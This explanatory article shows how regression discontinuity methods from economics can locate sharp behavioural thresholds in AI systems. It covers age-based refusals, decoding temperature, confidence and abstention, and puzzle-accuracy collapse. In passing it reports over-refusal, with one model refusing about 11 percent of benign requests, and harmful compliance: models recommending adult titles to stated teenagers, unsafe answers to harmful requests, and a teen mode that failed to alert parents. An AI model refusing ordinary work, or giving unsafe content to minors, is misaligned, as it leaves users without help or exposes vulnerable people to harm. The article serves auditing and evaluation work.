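# Finding sharp behavioral thresholds in AI systems with regression discontinuity methods

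## What is a behavioral threshold, and what does regression discontinuity measure?

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for measuring how much an outcome changes at a particular value of a numeric variable, such as a test score or an age. Two education researchers introduced it in 1960, and economists now use it widely to evaluate policies that apply only above or below a set value. It is also suited to auditing AI systems, which may change their behavior abruptly when an input passes a certain value. The people who use, test or regulate a system often do not know where that value lies, or whether there is one.

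In an invented example, a chatbot stores each user's date of birth in their profile. An auditor opens many accounts with different dates of birth and sends the same request for a margarita recipe from each one. The chatbot mostly refuses when the stated age is young and mostly gives the recipe when it is older. The auditor can see only the requests and replies, not the code, the training data or the company's policy.

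The *running variable*, written x, is the numeric input along which the auditor looks for a change. Here it is the user's stated age, in days, on the day of the request. The *response curve*, written m(x), is the probability of a refusal at each age. It has to be a probability because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and because small differences between requests can change the response. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether chatbots act on the information they have about a user, reports a real case similar to the invented one. Given the same information showing that a user was a teenager, Google's Gemini refused some questions about alcohol and answered others.

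A response curve also applies to only one kind of request, so an auditor can't infer much about the age curve for films from the one for margaritas. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six language models that the user was a teenager, then made various requests. Qwen3.5-27B gave inappropriate answers to none of the 43 requests about substance use or sexual content, but to 80 percent of the 75 ordinary requests for films and series, often by recommending titles rated for adults.

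A *threshold* is a value of x at which the system's behavior changes abruptly, whether or not anyone set it. A *cutoff* is a value that people have written into a rule. For example, ChatGPT has a cutoff at 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, the company moves users into a version with extra protections if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version might still answer questions about cocktails just as the adult version does, so that there is no threshold at 18 for those questions. Or the model might have learned the American drinking age from its training text and refuse to answer them for users under 21, which would be a threshold that nobody wrote into a rule.

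Refusals can fall with age in quite different ways. These invented figures give the refusal rate, in percent, for three imaginary chatbots.

| Stated age | 19 | 20 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 21 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Steep slope | 94 | 73 | 54 | 50 | 31 | 10 |
| Kink at 21 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 74 | 54 |

An auditor who tested only ages 19 and 23 could not tell the jump in the top row from the steep slope in the middle row, because both chatbots' refusal rates fall from 94 percent to 10 percent. Between ages 20.9 and 21.1, refusals drop by 84 points in the top row but only 4 in the middle row. If the gap narrows to a single day, the first drop is still 84 points, while the second is less than a tenth of a point. A *jump* is the change that remains as the gap shrinks toward zero. A *kink* is a change of slope without a jump, as in the bottom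 row, where refusals stay flat up to age 21 and then fall by 20 points a year.

### The scholarship problem

Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method to study whether winning a merit award changed what students later did, such as whether they enrolled in postgraduate programs. Comparing all winners with all losers would not have answered this, because winners had higher test scores, and students with higher scores tend to do better later with or without an award. But the award went to everyone who scored at or above a fixed mark. As Lee and Lemieux (2009) retell the argument in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, students just below the mark make a good comparison for students just above it, and there is no obvious reason except the award for later outcomes to jump at exactly that score. Economists mostly ignored the design until the late 1990s. Hahn, Todd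 and van der Klaauw (2001) then formalized it in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*.

The comparison near the cutoff can have the opposite sign from the overall comparison. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) uses data on 2,629 Turkish municipalities after the 1994 mayoral elections. In places that elected a mayor from an Islamic party, a smaller share of young women finished high school than elsewhere. Among close races, however, the share was higher where the Islamic party had barely won than where it had barely lost. The overall difference was negative because, across most of the data, completion falls as the Islamic party's margin rises, and this trend outweighs any effect of the mayors themselves.

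In symbols, the jump at a point c is a difference of two limits:

jump at c = lim(x↓c) m(x) − lim(x↑c) m(x)

The first term is the value the response curve approaches as x falls to c from above, and the second is the value it approaches from below. For the top row of the table, the jump at twenty-one is 10 − 94 = −84 points. These limits can't be observed directly because a finite dataset runs out of cases as the window around c narrows. Every estimate therefore uses data from some distance away, and that distance (the bandwidth, h) can change the answer. Thistlethwaite and Campbell faced this problem when they introduced the method. They had test scores only in intervals, and they acknowledged that the method extrapolates.

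### Why the other factors must be continuous

The formula describes a jump in a curve. To read the jump as the effect of the award takes an assumption, and some notation shows where it enters. Let Y(1) be the outcome a student would have with the award, and Y(0) the outcome the same student would have without it. Above the cutoff everyone has the award, so the data contain only Y(1). Below it they contain only Y(0). At no score do the data contain both, which rules out the usual remedy of comparing treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. What the analyst can compute is the average of Y(1) just above c minus the average of Y(0) just below c. Adding and subtracting the average of Y(0) just above c, which nobody observes, splits this into two parts:

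observed jump = (average effect of the award at c) + (the jump in Y(0) at c that would have happened anyway)

Under the continuity assumption, the second part is zero. The assumption is that if nobody had received the award, average outcomes would not have jumped at the cutoff c, however steeply they rose or fell with the test score.

Age cutoffs show how the assumption can fail, because several laws and customs can take effect at the same birthday. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of toxicology results from fatally injured American drivers aged 16 to 25, lists this as a limitation. Its conclusion depends on the drinking age being the only thing that changes at twenty-one, but people also leave college and start full-time work at about that age. The study found a sharp jump in alcohol use at twenty-one and a flatter slope afterward. It attributed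 the jump to the law and the change in slope to growing up. That seems sensible, because people start jobs or marry at different times over several years but gain the right to buy alcohol on a single day.

Even when continuity holds, the result applies only at the cutoff. The Turkish estimate covers municipalities where the Islamic party was competitive, not the many where it lost heavily. Similarly, we can't infer from the chatbot's 84-point drop at age 21 how it treats a 14-year-old user.

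### Sharp and fuzzy designs

In a *sharp* design, crossing the cutoff changes the treatment for everyone. All students above the mark get the award and no student below it does. In a *fuzzy* design, crossing the cutoff changes only the probability of treatment. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, use the example of HIV care in South Africa, where patients became eligible for immediate drug treatment if their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was below 350 per microliter. Not every eligible patient started treatment, so comparing patients on either side of 350 gives the effect of being eligible. This is smaller than the effect of the drugs if eligibility changed treatment for only some patients.

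To recover the effect of the treatment, analysts divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the probability of treatment. A study of ChatGPT's teen version would need this correction because a user's stated age does not fully determine who gets that version. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on OpenAI's support pages, describes software that guesses a user's age from signals such as the topics discussed, the hours of use and the age of the account. It can classify an account as a teenager's whatever date of birth the user gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who states an age of seventeen gets the teen version, as do 40 percent of those who state eighteen. If refusals fall by 45 percentage points between the two groups, the teen version raises refusals by 45 / 0.60 = 75 points among users whose version depends on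 the age they state. The division is valid only if stating eighteen affects refusals through the version alone and never puts anyone in the teen version who would otherwise have stayed out of it.

"Sharp" and "fuzzy" describe the treatment, not the outcome, so randomness in the answers doesn't make a design fuzzy. The chatbot with a jump at twenty-one still refuses one request in ten from older users, but the design is sharp if some internal switch flips for every account at twenty-one.

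### The auditor's task runs the other way

An economist using regression discontinuity starts from a known rule and asks what effect the treatment had. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) requires that the score, the cutoff and the rule linking them to the treatment exist beforehand, and that the rule be known and verifiable. A researcher's hypothesis about the rule is not enough.

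The auditor of the margarita chatbot has no such rule. The chatbot may have a teen version, a filter or a line in its hidden instructions, or it may only have a tendency that the model learned in training. The auditor wants to know whether m(x) jumps and, if so, at what age and by how much.

Part of the economist's method still applies after this reversal. A jump is still a difference between two limits, and the auditor still compares cases just above and just below a candidate threshold. Identifying the cause is harder. A jump at age twenty-one shows that behavior changes there, but the auditor needs other evidence to say which component changes it. Searching for a threshold also makes false positives more likely. A known cutoff requires only one comparison, while an auditor who scans thousands of ages will find some that look like jumps by chance, so estimating an undisclosed threshold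 requires its own methods.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) contains a small real instance of the reversed task. The audit looked for groups of answers for which a language model's confidence scores were unreliable. A decision tree, a program that learns simple yes-or-no rules from data, singled out a group nobody had anticipated, answers longer than 1,018 tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write). In a sample of 572 answers, this rule picked out 33. A mechanical rule that selected answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picked out 32 of these 33. The data therefore gave almost no basis for choosing between 1,018 and 1,024, since a search can locate a threshold only as precisely as the observations around it allow.

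Sometimes the auditor also lacks a good running variable. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the teen version launched. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the testers wanted to know, among other things, how bad a conversation had to become before ChatGPT alerted a parent, which is a question about a threshold. On one account, a tester posing as a thirteen-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself; on another, a tester continued for 30 minutes. Some conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted an hour without triggering an alert. Duration is easy to measure, but the alerts presumably depend on how serious the conversation is, and seriousness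 has no ready-made scale. The tests found a serious failure of the alerts but could not locate a threshold, if one exists.

### Experiments and logs

Auditors get their data either from *experiments*, in which they set x themselves, as in the margarita example, or from *logs*, which are records of ordinary use in which users set x. How hard it is to justify the continuity assumption depends on who sets x.

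Lee and Lemieux point out that a randomized experiment is a special case of regression discontinuity. A researcher could give each person a random number between 0 and 4 and treat those who draw 2 or more. Because the numbers are assigned at random, they are unrelated to the people, so the average of Y(0) is the same at every number and therefore continuous. An auditor can do the same by drawing a stated age at random for each copy of the request, so that the wording, the hour and the account history have the same distribution at every age. With an AI system, unlike with a student, the auditor can also observe nearly the same case on both sides of the threshold, by sending the identical request from a fresh account with a stated age one day short of twenty-one and from another one day older, as many times as the budget allows.

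The arrangement works only if the edit changes x and nothing else. Misra and colleagues replaced one adjective in teenage users' requests for films and series, so that "engaging" series became "explicit" ones. The rate of inappropriate answers fell by 57.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, while the same kind of edit raised it by at least as much in Gemini-3-Flash. As the researchers acknowledge, the new word may also change what the user is asking for. Editing a date of birth is cleaner, although a step from December 31, 2005, to January 1, 2006, changes the day, month and year at once. An auditor can avoid that by running the test in the middle of a month, so that the birth dates on either side of the twenty-first-birthday cutoff differ only in the day.

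The tested values also need to fall on both sides of the suspected threshold and lie close together. Misra and colleagues varied the user's age from thirteen to sixteen in one smaller model, and the gap between requests with and without the suggestive word persisted at every age. All those ages are below eighteen, so the test could not have revealed a jump at eighteen. Whole years are also a coarse scale. If refusals fall sharply between twenty and twenty-one, we can't tell a jump from a very steep slope using those two ages alone. In the South African data, Cattaneo and colleagues had 1,229 distinct cell counts among 11,306 patients and treated the scale as close enough to continuous. Ages from sixteen to twenty-five, counted in days, give more than 3,000 values.

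Researchers who use logs have to argue that continuity holds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has no age rule. It refuses 60 percent of drink requests that mention getting drunk and 10 percent of the rest. Suppose also that, because people celebrate their twenty-first birthdays, the share of requests that mention getting drunk rises from 10 percent just before that age to 40 percent just after. Refusals then rise from 15 percent to 30 percent. The logs contain a real jump of 15 points at twenty-one, but it comes from a change in what users ask, not from a threshold in the system.

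Lee and Lemieux give a condition under which this cannot happen, and it concerns how much control people have over x. Let W stand for everything about a user that was settled before x was. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(W = w | x) = f(x | w) · Pr(W = w) / f(x)

where f(x | w) is the density of x among users of type w, and f(x) is the density among all users. If each type's density is continuous at c, the right-hand side is continuous there, and so is the mix of types on the left. People may influence x a good deal, provided that they cannot place it exactly. Lee and Lemieux illustrate this with an exam that carries a scholarship for scoring 50 percent. If half the questions are trivial, students who know about the scholarship can check their answers and make sure of passing, so those who barely fail are all students who did not know. If no question is trivial, the informed students can study harder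 but cannot choose their score, and near the pass mark luck decides.

By this standard, a stated date of birth is a poor running variable in logs, because users can type any date and a seventeen-year-old who has been refused once has a reason to claim to be eighteen. An abuse score from a program that deletes comments above a cutoff is closer to the difficult exam. Writers can soften a comment, but they can't aim for 0.79 over 0.81, at least until they can see the score or keep resubmitting. The auditor can also check part of this argument against the data. Anything fixed before x, such as the age of the account or the user's language, should look the same just above and just below the candidate threshold. A break in one of these traits suggests that the users differ across the threshold. Smoothness in all of them is weaker evidence that the users are alike, because they may differ in a trait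 that the logs never recorded.

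## Do AI systems have sharp thresholds, or do scoring and decoding make them look sharp?

Researchers have measured response curves for several kinds of AI behavior, including choosing at random, advising on loans, declining to answer questions and solving puzzles. Some curves jump sharply and others change gradually. But a jump can also come from decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, or from how researchers score the answers. An auditor has to rule out both before concluding that the model itself changes abruptly.

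### Decoding can turn a slope into a jump

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step, called *decoding*, then picks one. Whoever runs the model controls this step with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1 the program draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computed. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest one. If a model has only two possible answers and gives one of them probability q, the program picks that answer with probability

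q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

where T is the temperature. Imagine a model whose probability of recommending a loan rises slowly with the applicant's credit score, from 45 to 55 percent. These figures, calculated from the formula, show how often the program would recommend the loan, in percent.

| Temperature | Model's probability 45% | 49% | 51% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 49 | 51 | 55 |
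| 0.1 | 12 | 40 | 60 | 88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At temperature 0, the gentle slope becomes a jump of 100 points. If a bank runs the model at temperature 0, its applicants face that jump, so the bank's system has a threshold there even though the model's probabilities barely change. The jump exists only in the audit if the bank runs the model at temperature 1 and the auditor tested it at 0.

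Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran a test much like this one. They prompted Mistral 7B, a small open model that was current in mid-2024, to act as a loan officer and either decide whether to approve a loan or set its interest rate. The applicants were Black or white men with credit scores from 500 to 850. Below 600, the model's interest rates were higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, but so was its confidence in approving them. Both gaps narrowed as scores passed 650.

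Running the model at temperature 0 made identical prompts give identical answers, so any difference between two answers had to come from a difference in wording. But an interest-rate curve measured this way has to consist of steps. At each credit score the model writes a single figure, perhaps 6 percent or 5.5 percent, and it must switch from one to the other between two neighboring scores, even if the underlying probabilities shift slowly. An auditor can learn more about thresholds from a graded confidence in approval than from a rate or a bare yes or no.

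Cook and Kazinnik found that the racial gaps were especially pronounced around the boundaries for fair and good credit. Lenders use such boundaries as cutoffs, so a model might have learned thresholds there from its training text. But the gap between two groups at the same credit score could widen near a boundary without either group's curve jumping there, so a wider gap does not by itself show a threshold.

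### A jump that temperature does not explain

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found a much clearer case. They asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and sent each prompt 100 times. If a model followed the instruction, its share of "1" answers would equal p, giving a straight line. At p = 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 percent of calls. Its response curve was close to a step, near 0 below one half and near 100 percent above it. The other seven models they tested produced much the same step.

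Yang and Zhang first suspected that the temperature was too low, so they raised it to 2, the highest value that Gemini's interface allows, but the step remained. At temperature 2, a model that put 49 percent on "1" would have produced it 49.5 percent of the time, so the probabilities must already have been extreme when the program picked the final digit. A plausible explanation is that the models choose the likelier answer in the reasoning they write before the digit. In a more realistic version of the test, five models had to assign an ambiguous fragment of genetic sequence to one of two genes. They correctly worked out that they should choose gene A 40 percent of the time, but almost never chose it.

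The location of the threshold is also unusually stable, and even a strong preference for one word did not move it by one percentage point. When p was exactly 50 percent, the models preferred some words to others, and Gemini tended to pick "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien". At 49 percent, Gemini never picked "sun" in the first position, where it had favored the word most.

When asked for two answers in the same response, the model still switched its first answer from "0" to "1" at p = 50 percent, but its second answer switched the other way, from nearly always "1" at p = 49 percent to nearly always "0" just above 50 percent. The rate of "1" averaged over the two answers is therefore about one half on both sides of the threshold, so an auditor who pooled them would find no jump, even though each answer's rate jumps by almost 100 points.

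The step also depends on the kind of request. Yang and Zhang gave the models a betting game in which the best strategy is to mix heads and tails in a certain proportion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still gave a step as that proportion changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 gave irregular curves that were neither steps nor correct. Recasting a similar game as a business decision made the curves erratic. A threshold found with a bare instruction may therefore not hold in a more involved prompt.

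### Declining to answer is more gradual

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. In the first round, it had to pick one of four answers. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its pick, rescaled to match how often such picks were right. In the second round, it could also decline to answer, and it did so on 57 percent of the questions.

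With first-round confidence as the running variable, the fitted curve shows GPT-4o declining half of the questions at a confidence of about 77 percent. The share it declines falls gradually around that point, from roughly 73 percent at a confidence of 57 percent to about 27 percent at a confidence of 97 percent.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and cannot contain a jump. Still, if GPT-4o had switched abruptly at 77 percent, the fitted curve would have been nearly vertical there. Random decoding does not explain the gradual slope either, because they ran GPT-4o at temperature 0. The model either answered or declined each question, so the slope appears only in averages over many questions. GPT-4o might still be applying a sharp rule to an internal signal that the measured confidence tracks imperfectly.

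They also tested whether confidence causes the decision, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could edit. They added a pattern of numbers to that activity to push confidence up or down. The share of questions that Gemma declined fell from 66.5 percent with the strongest downward push to 7.0 percent with the strongest upward push. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot control x this way.

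A cutoff in a prompt does not guarantee a threshold at the same value in the model's behavior. In another experiment, the researchers told each model to decline whenever its confidence was below T percent, varying T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both T and first-round confidence strongly predicted whether a model declined, but the prompt's wording also mattered a good deal. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the cutoff reached 80 percent, and only about a third above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that led Gemma to decline every question at a cutoff of 100.

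### Refusals of harmful requests

For refusals, the obvious running variable is how harmful the request is. Many tests only classify requests as harmful or benign, so they can't show whether refusal rises gradually or jumps as harmfulness increases. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models this way. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of benign requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30 percent of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 percent of benign requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71 percent of harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated.

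These figures show that models differ greatly, but they don't show where between benign and harmful a model starts to refuse, or how suddenly. They also aren't two points on one response curve, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. An unsafe-answer rate of 0.30 percent therefore doesn't mean a refusal rate of 99.70 percent.

To draw the curve, an auditor would need requests that become more harmful in small steps, such as questions about a medicine that range from how to store it to what dose is dangerous. People would have to rank the requests by harmfulness, and each step would change the wording too.

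Labeling can also make a gradual change look sharp. Al Hasan and Biswas had two other language models act as judges and label each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Real responses are often mixed, with a warning followed by some help. If responses become gradually less helpful as severity rises, a judge with only a few labels still has to switch from "compliance" to "refusal" somewhere, and the plot will show a jump created by the labeling. The two judges gave very similar rates of benign refusals but differed substantially on which responses were unsafe. An auditor who finds a jump with one judge should therefore check whether it appears in the same place with another.

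### Why accuracy collapses on long puzzles

The best-known sharp changes in AI behavior are changes in ability. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. The paper used four puzzles that can be enlarged one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

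The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and counted an attempt as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with larger stacks. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

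Part of this shape follows from the scoring. Suppose an answer has k parts and the model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability s^k. With k = 10, raising s from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 35 to 90 percent. A 9-point improvement on each part therefore raises the score by about 55 points.

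In the Tower of Hanoi, k roughly doubles with each added disk. The next table shows the calculated percentage of fully correct solutions for two hypothetical models whose accuracy per move is the same at every puzzle size.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 | 94 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 1 | 60 |
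| 10 | 1,023 | 0 | 36 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0 | 13 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 2 |

The model with 99 percent accuracy per move doesn't change between five and nine disks, even though its performance seems to collapse there. The better model makes a tenth as many errors, and its performance curve has much the same shape but drops about three disks later.

Some of the Apple results fit this account. If the error rate per move is constant, the first mistake should come after a similar number of moves in puzzles of any size, and long before the end of a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, so its error rate was not constant. It also failed River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people in a small boat,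 with three pairs of people. The solution takes only 11 moves, so 99 percent accuracy per move would give a success rate of 90 percent. Accuracy per move evidently depends on the puzzle and can worsen as the puzzle grows, and multiplying it over many moves makes the decline look steeper.

The collapse still matters, because someone who needs a complete and correct list of moves gets nothing usable from a model that makes one mistake in 100 moves. But it is weak evidence that the model reasons differently at seven disks than at nine.

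Critics suggested that the models fail because random sampling occasionally picks a bad token in a long list of moves, so Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. Its accuracy still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it did so at eight disks instead of nine. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with sampling it solved 18.2 percent. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause. Temperature 0 also makes the drop look sharper than it is. The prompt is always the same for a given number of disks, so a fully deterministic model would give the same list of moves every time, and its accuracy could only be 0 or 100 percent.

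### Token limits and unsolvable puzzles

A test can also create a sharp drop in scores by making success impossible above a certain problem size. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, relay A. Lawsen's objection that the Apple study was unfair because of token limits. The number of moves in some of the puzzles grows exponentially, and a model that runs out of tokens can't finish however well it reasons.

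Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and their prompt asked for complete lists of moves both in the working and in the final answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, the two lists need some 82,000 tokens for twelve disks, which exceeds the limit, but only about 5,000 for eight. The limit could therefore produce a sharp drop in accuracy at eleven or twelve disks, but not the one at seven or eight. In a revised version of the paper, they removed all stacks of more than twelve disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. A response cut off by the token limit would be correct up to the point where it stopped.

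Critics also objected to the larger versions of River Crossing. The original test used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but with six or more pairs the puzzle has no solution unless the boat holds at least four people. Accuracy at those sizes was therefore bound to be zero, even for a model that correctly recognized that the puzzle was unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised version and noted that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

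Rameshkumar and colleagues built a test that largely avoids these problems. They gave models a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. They measured difficulty by the *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to tell which first step is right. The work needed grows linearly with the size of the task, and every task has a solution. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had scored 96 and 99 percent on an older test of the same skill, but the average lookahead in that test was below 2, so all of its tasks were easier than any threshold level. In the new test, the lookahead ranged from 2 to 800, and accuracy fell abruptly to zero. For reasoning models, this drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200.

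The researchers checked why each response had ended. R1 and o3-mini had rarely reached their token limits, and they tended to use fewer tokens on the harder problems. When the points formed a single chain with no wrong turns, accuracy still fell sharply for long chains if the links were shuffled, but it was nearly perfect if the links were listed in the order of the path. The answer was just as long and the scoring just as strict in both cases, so output length alone cannot explain the collapse; the models had trouble finding the next link in a shuffled list.

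The researchers then read a sample of R1's reasoning on large problems where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of 20 cases, it had overlooked a necessary link that had already appeared. After such a mistake, R1 usually continued to reason correctly, but along the wrong branch. Errors therefore accumulate in the reasoning, regardless of how the answers are scored.

A further experiment rewrote the same problems as chains of logical statements and required only the next step of the proof. Models no longer had to get every part of a long answer right, but accuracy still collapsed, and at smaller lookaheads. Accuracy settled near 50 percent with two possible next steps and near 25 percent with four, which is what guessing would give. An auditor who expected accuracy to fall to zero could mistake that plateau for remaining ability.

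These curves are also coarse. Rameshkumar and colleagues used ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of branches, so every measured accuracy is a multiple of 10 percent. The largest model they tested, o3, solved one of the ten two-branch problems at a lookahead of 300 and one of ten at 512. The data show a large fall in accuracy, but they can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

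### Cliffs in newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise in April with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy still dropped sharply, but at different levels of difficulty than before. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the problems, and on most puzzles it kept succeeding until the fifth or sixth level of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple team had also tested, often failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or steps.

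The ranking of the models changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, far beyond the others, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could still solve the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. In a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, all six models were perfect up to the third level, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth. So a given model has no single problem size at which it stops working. The makers of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have since released stronger models, so these failure points are probably already out of date.

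Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Any falling curve that isn't perfectly straight has such a point, so a gentle S-shaped decline would get a "collapse threshold" at its midpoint just as a sudden drop would. Their difficulty levels also make sharpness hard to judge, because one level can differ from the next in several ways at once. The average pass rate fell most between the third and fourth levels, possibly only because the puzzles got much harder there.

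They counted only complete, valid solutions as correct, and they did not raise the token limit as the puzzles grew. They note that if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the whole puzzle falls roughly as p to the power of the number of steps. The stronger models' accuracy drops sharply only on larger puzzles, as we would expect if those models simply made fewer errors per step.

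### Scores with a pass mark

Exact-match scoring makes a slope steeper, but it doesn't create a true jump. If s changes by a tiny amount, s^k changes by at most k times as much, so the drop still shrinks toward zero as the gap between test values narrows. A pass mark is different. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove a simple theorem about it. Let s(n) be a model's underlying success rate at scale n, and suppose that it never falls and approaches 1. Let the reported score be 0 when s(n) is below a pass mark τ and 1 when it is at or above τ. If

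s(N − 1) < τ ≤ s(N)

then the reported score jumps from 0 to 1 at N, however small the rise in s. In their example s(n) = 1 − 1/n and the pass mark is 0.9. Between n = 9 and n = 10 the success rate rises from 0.889 to 0.900, about one percentage point, and the reported score goes from 0 to 1. If the model must get two independent parts right, each with probability s(n), the switch moves from 10 to 20.

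The theorem formalizes an older argument. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent abilities", tasks at which small language models failed and larger ones suddenly succeeded. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scores and that smoother scores showed steady improvement. That dispute was about model size, whereas an auditor of one system varies the input, but the same mathematics applies. If an audit reports only whether a chatbot "passes" at each age, with a pass defined as at least 90 percent appropriate answers, the result will jump where the share of appropriate answers crosses 90 percent, even if that share changes slowly with age.

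The theorem shows that a score can jump without a jump in the model, but it doesn't show that any particular jump is an illusion. For example, in their own trial, Alpay and Alakkad gave nine models 23 problems, including six that asked where a given curve crosses a pass mark and how large the rise is there. Eight models got none of the six fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all six. The researchers attribute the contrast to exact-match scoring, which counted a problem as correct only if both parts were right.

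Their partial-credit scores do not support that reading very well. Under partial credit, Qwen3 14B earned 6 points out of 6, and the other models earned at most 1. Requiring both parts would reduce a success rate of one sixth to about one thirty-sixth and leave a rate of 1 unchanged, so exact matching widened a gap that was already large. By Alpay and Alakkad's criterion, a break that remains in a smoother score is evidence of a real one. But the nine models come from five laboratories and differ in many ways, and none falls inside the gap, so the trial cannot establish whether ability rises gradually or suddenly there.

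### How to tell the cases apart

Researchers can distinguish a steep slope from a jump by testing values that are closer together, but they need other checks to determine whether the jump comes from the model, the decoding or the score.

| Cause of the cliff | With test values closer together | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Jump remains | Sample repeatedly or read the probabilities |
| Exact match of many parts | Drop shrinks | Score each part |
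| Pass mark or judge's label | Jump can remain | Report the underlying score |
| Token limit | Jump can remain | Raise the limit |
| Abrupt change in the model's probabilities | Jump remains | None of these changes removes it |

To check for an effect of decoding, the auditor can repeat each request at the temperature that the deployed system uses. This takes few calls when the apparent jump is large. If a model really recommended a loan 49 percent of the time, the chance that 20 independent requests would all return "no" is less than 1 in 500,000. Some services also report the probability of each token, so the auditor can measure it without repeating the request. With a reasoning model, though, the probability of the final token can be misleading, because once the reasoning has ended in "so the answer is no", the next token is almost certain to be "no", even if a fresh run would have reached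 "yes". The auditor has to regenerate the whole response, including the reasoning.

Partial credit is difficult to use with puzzles because a single illegal move makes every later move hard to mark. The position of the first error is more useful. Among attempts that are correct up to a given move, the auditor can calculate the share that go wrong at the next one and compare that rate across puzzle sizes. If the rate stays near 1 percent while exact-match accuracy falls from 73 percent to 8 percent, accuracy is falling because the same small error rate compounds over more moves. If the rate jumps from 1 percent to 20 percent between seven and eight disks, the model is doing something different with the larger puzzle.

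A token limit is easier to test. If doubling the limit moves the sharp drop in performance, the limit was at least part of the cause. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined records of why each response ended, which provide the same information with less work. For puzzles, an ordinary solver can confirm beforehand that every item has a solution that fits within the limit.

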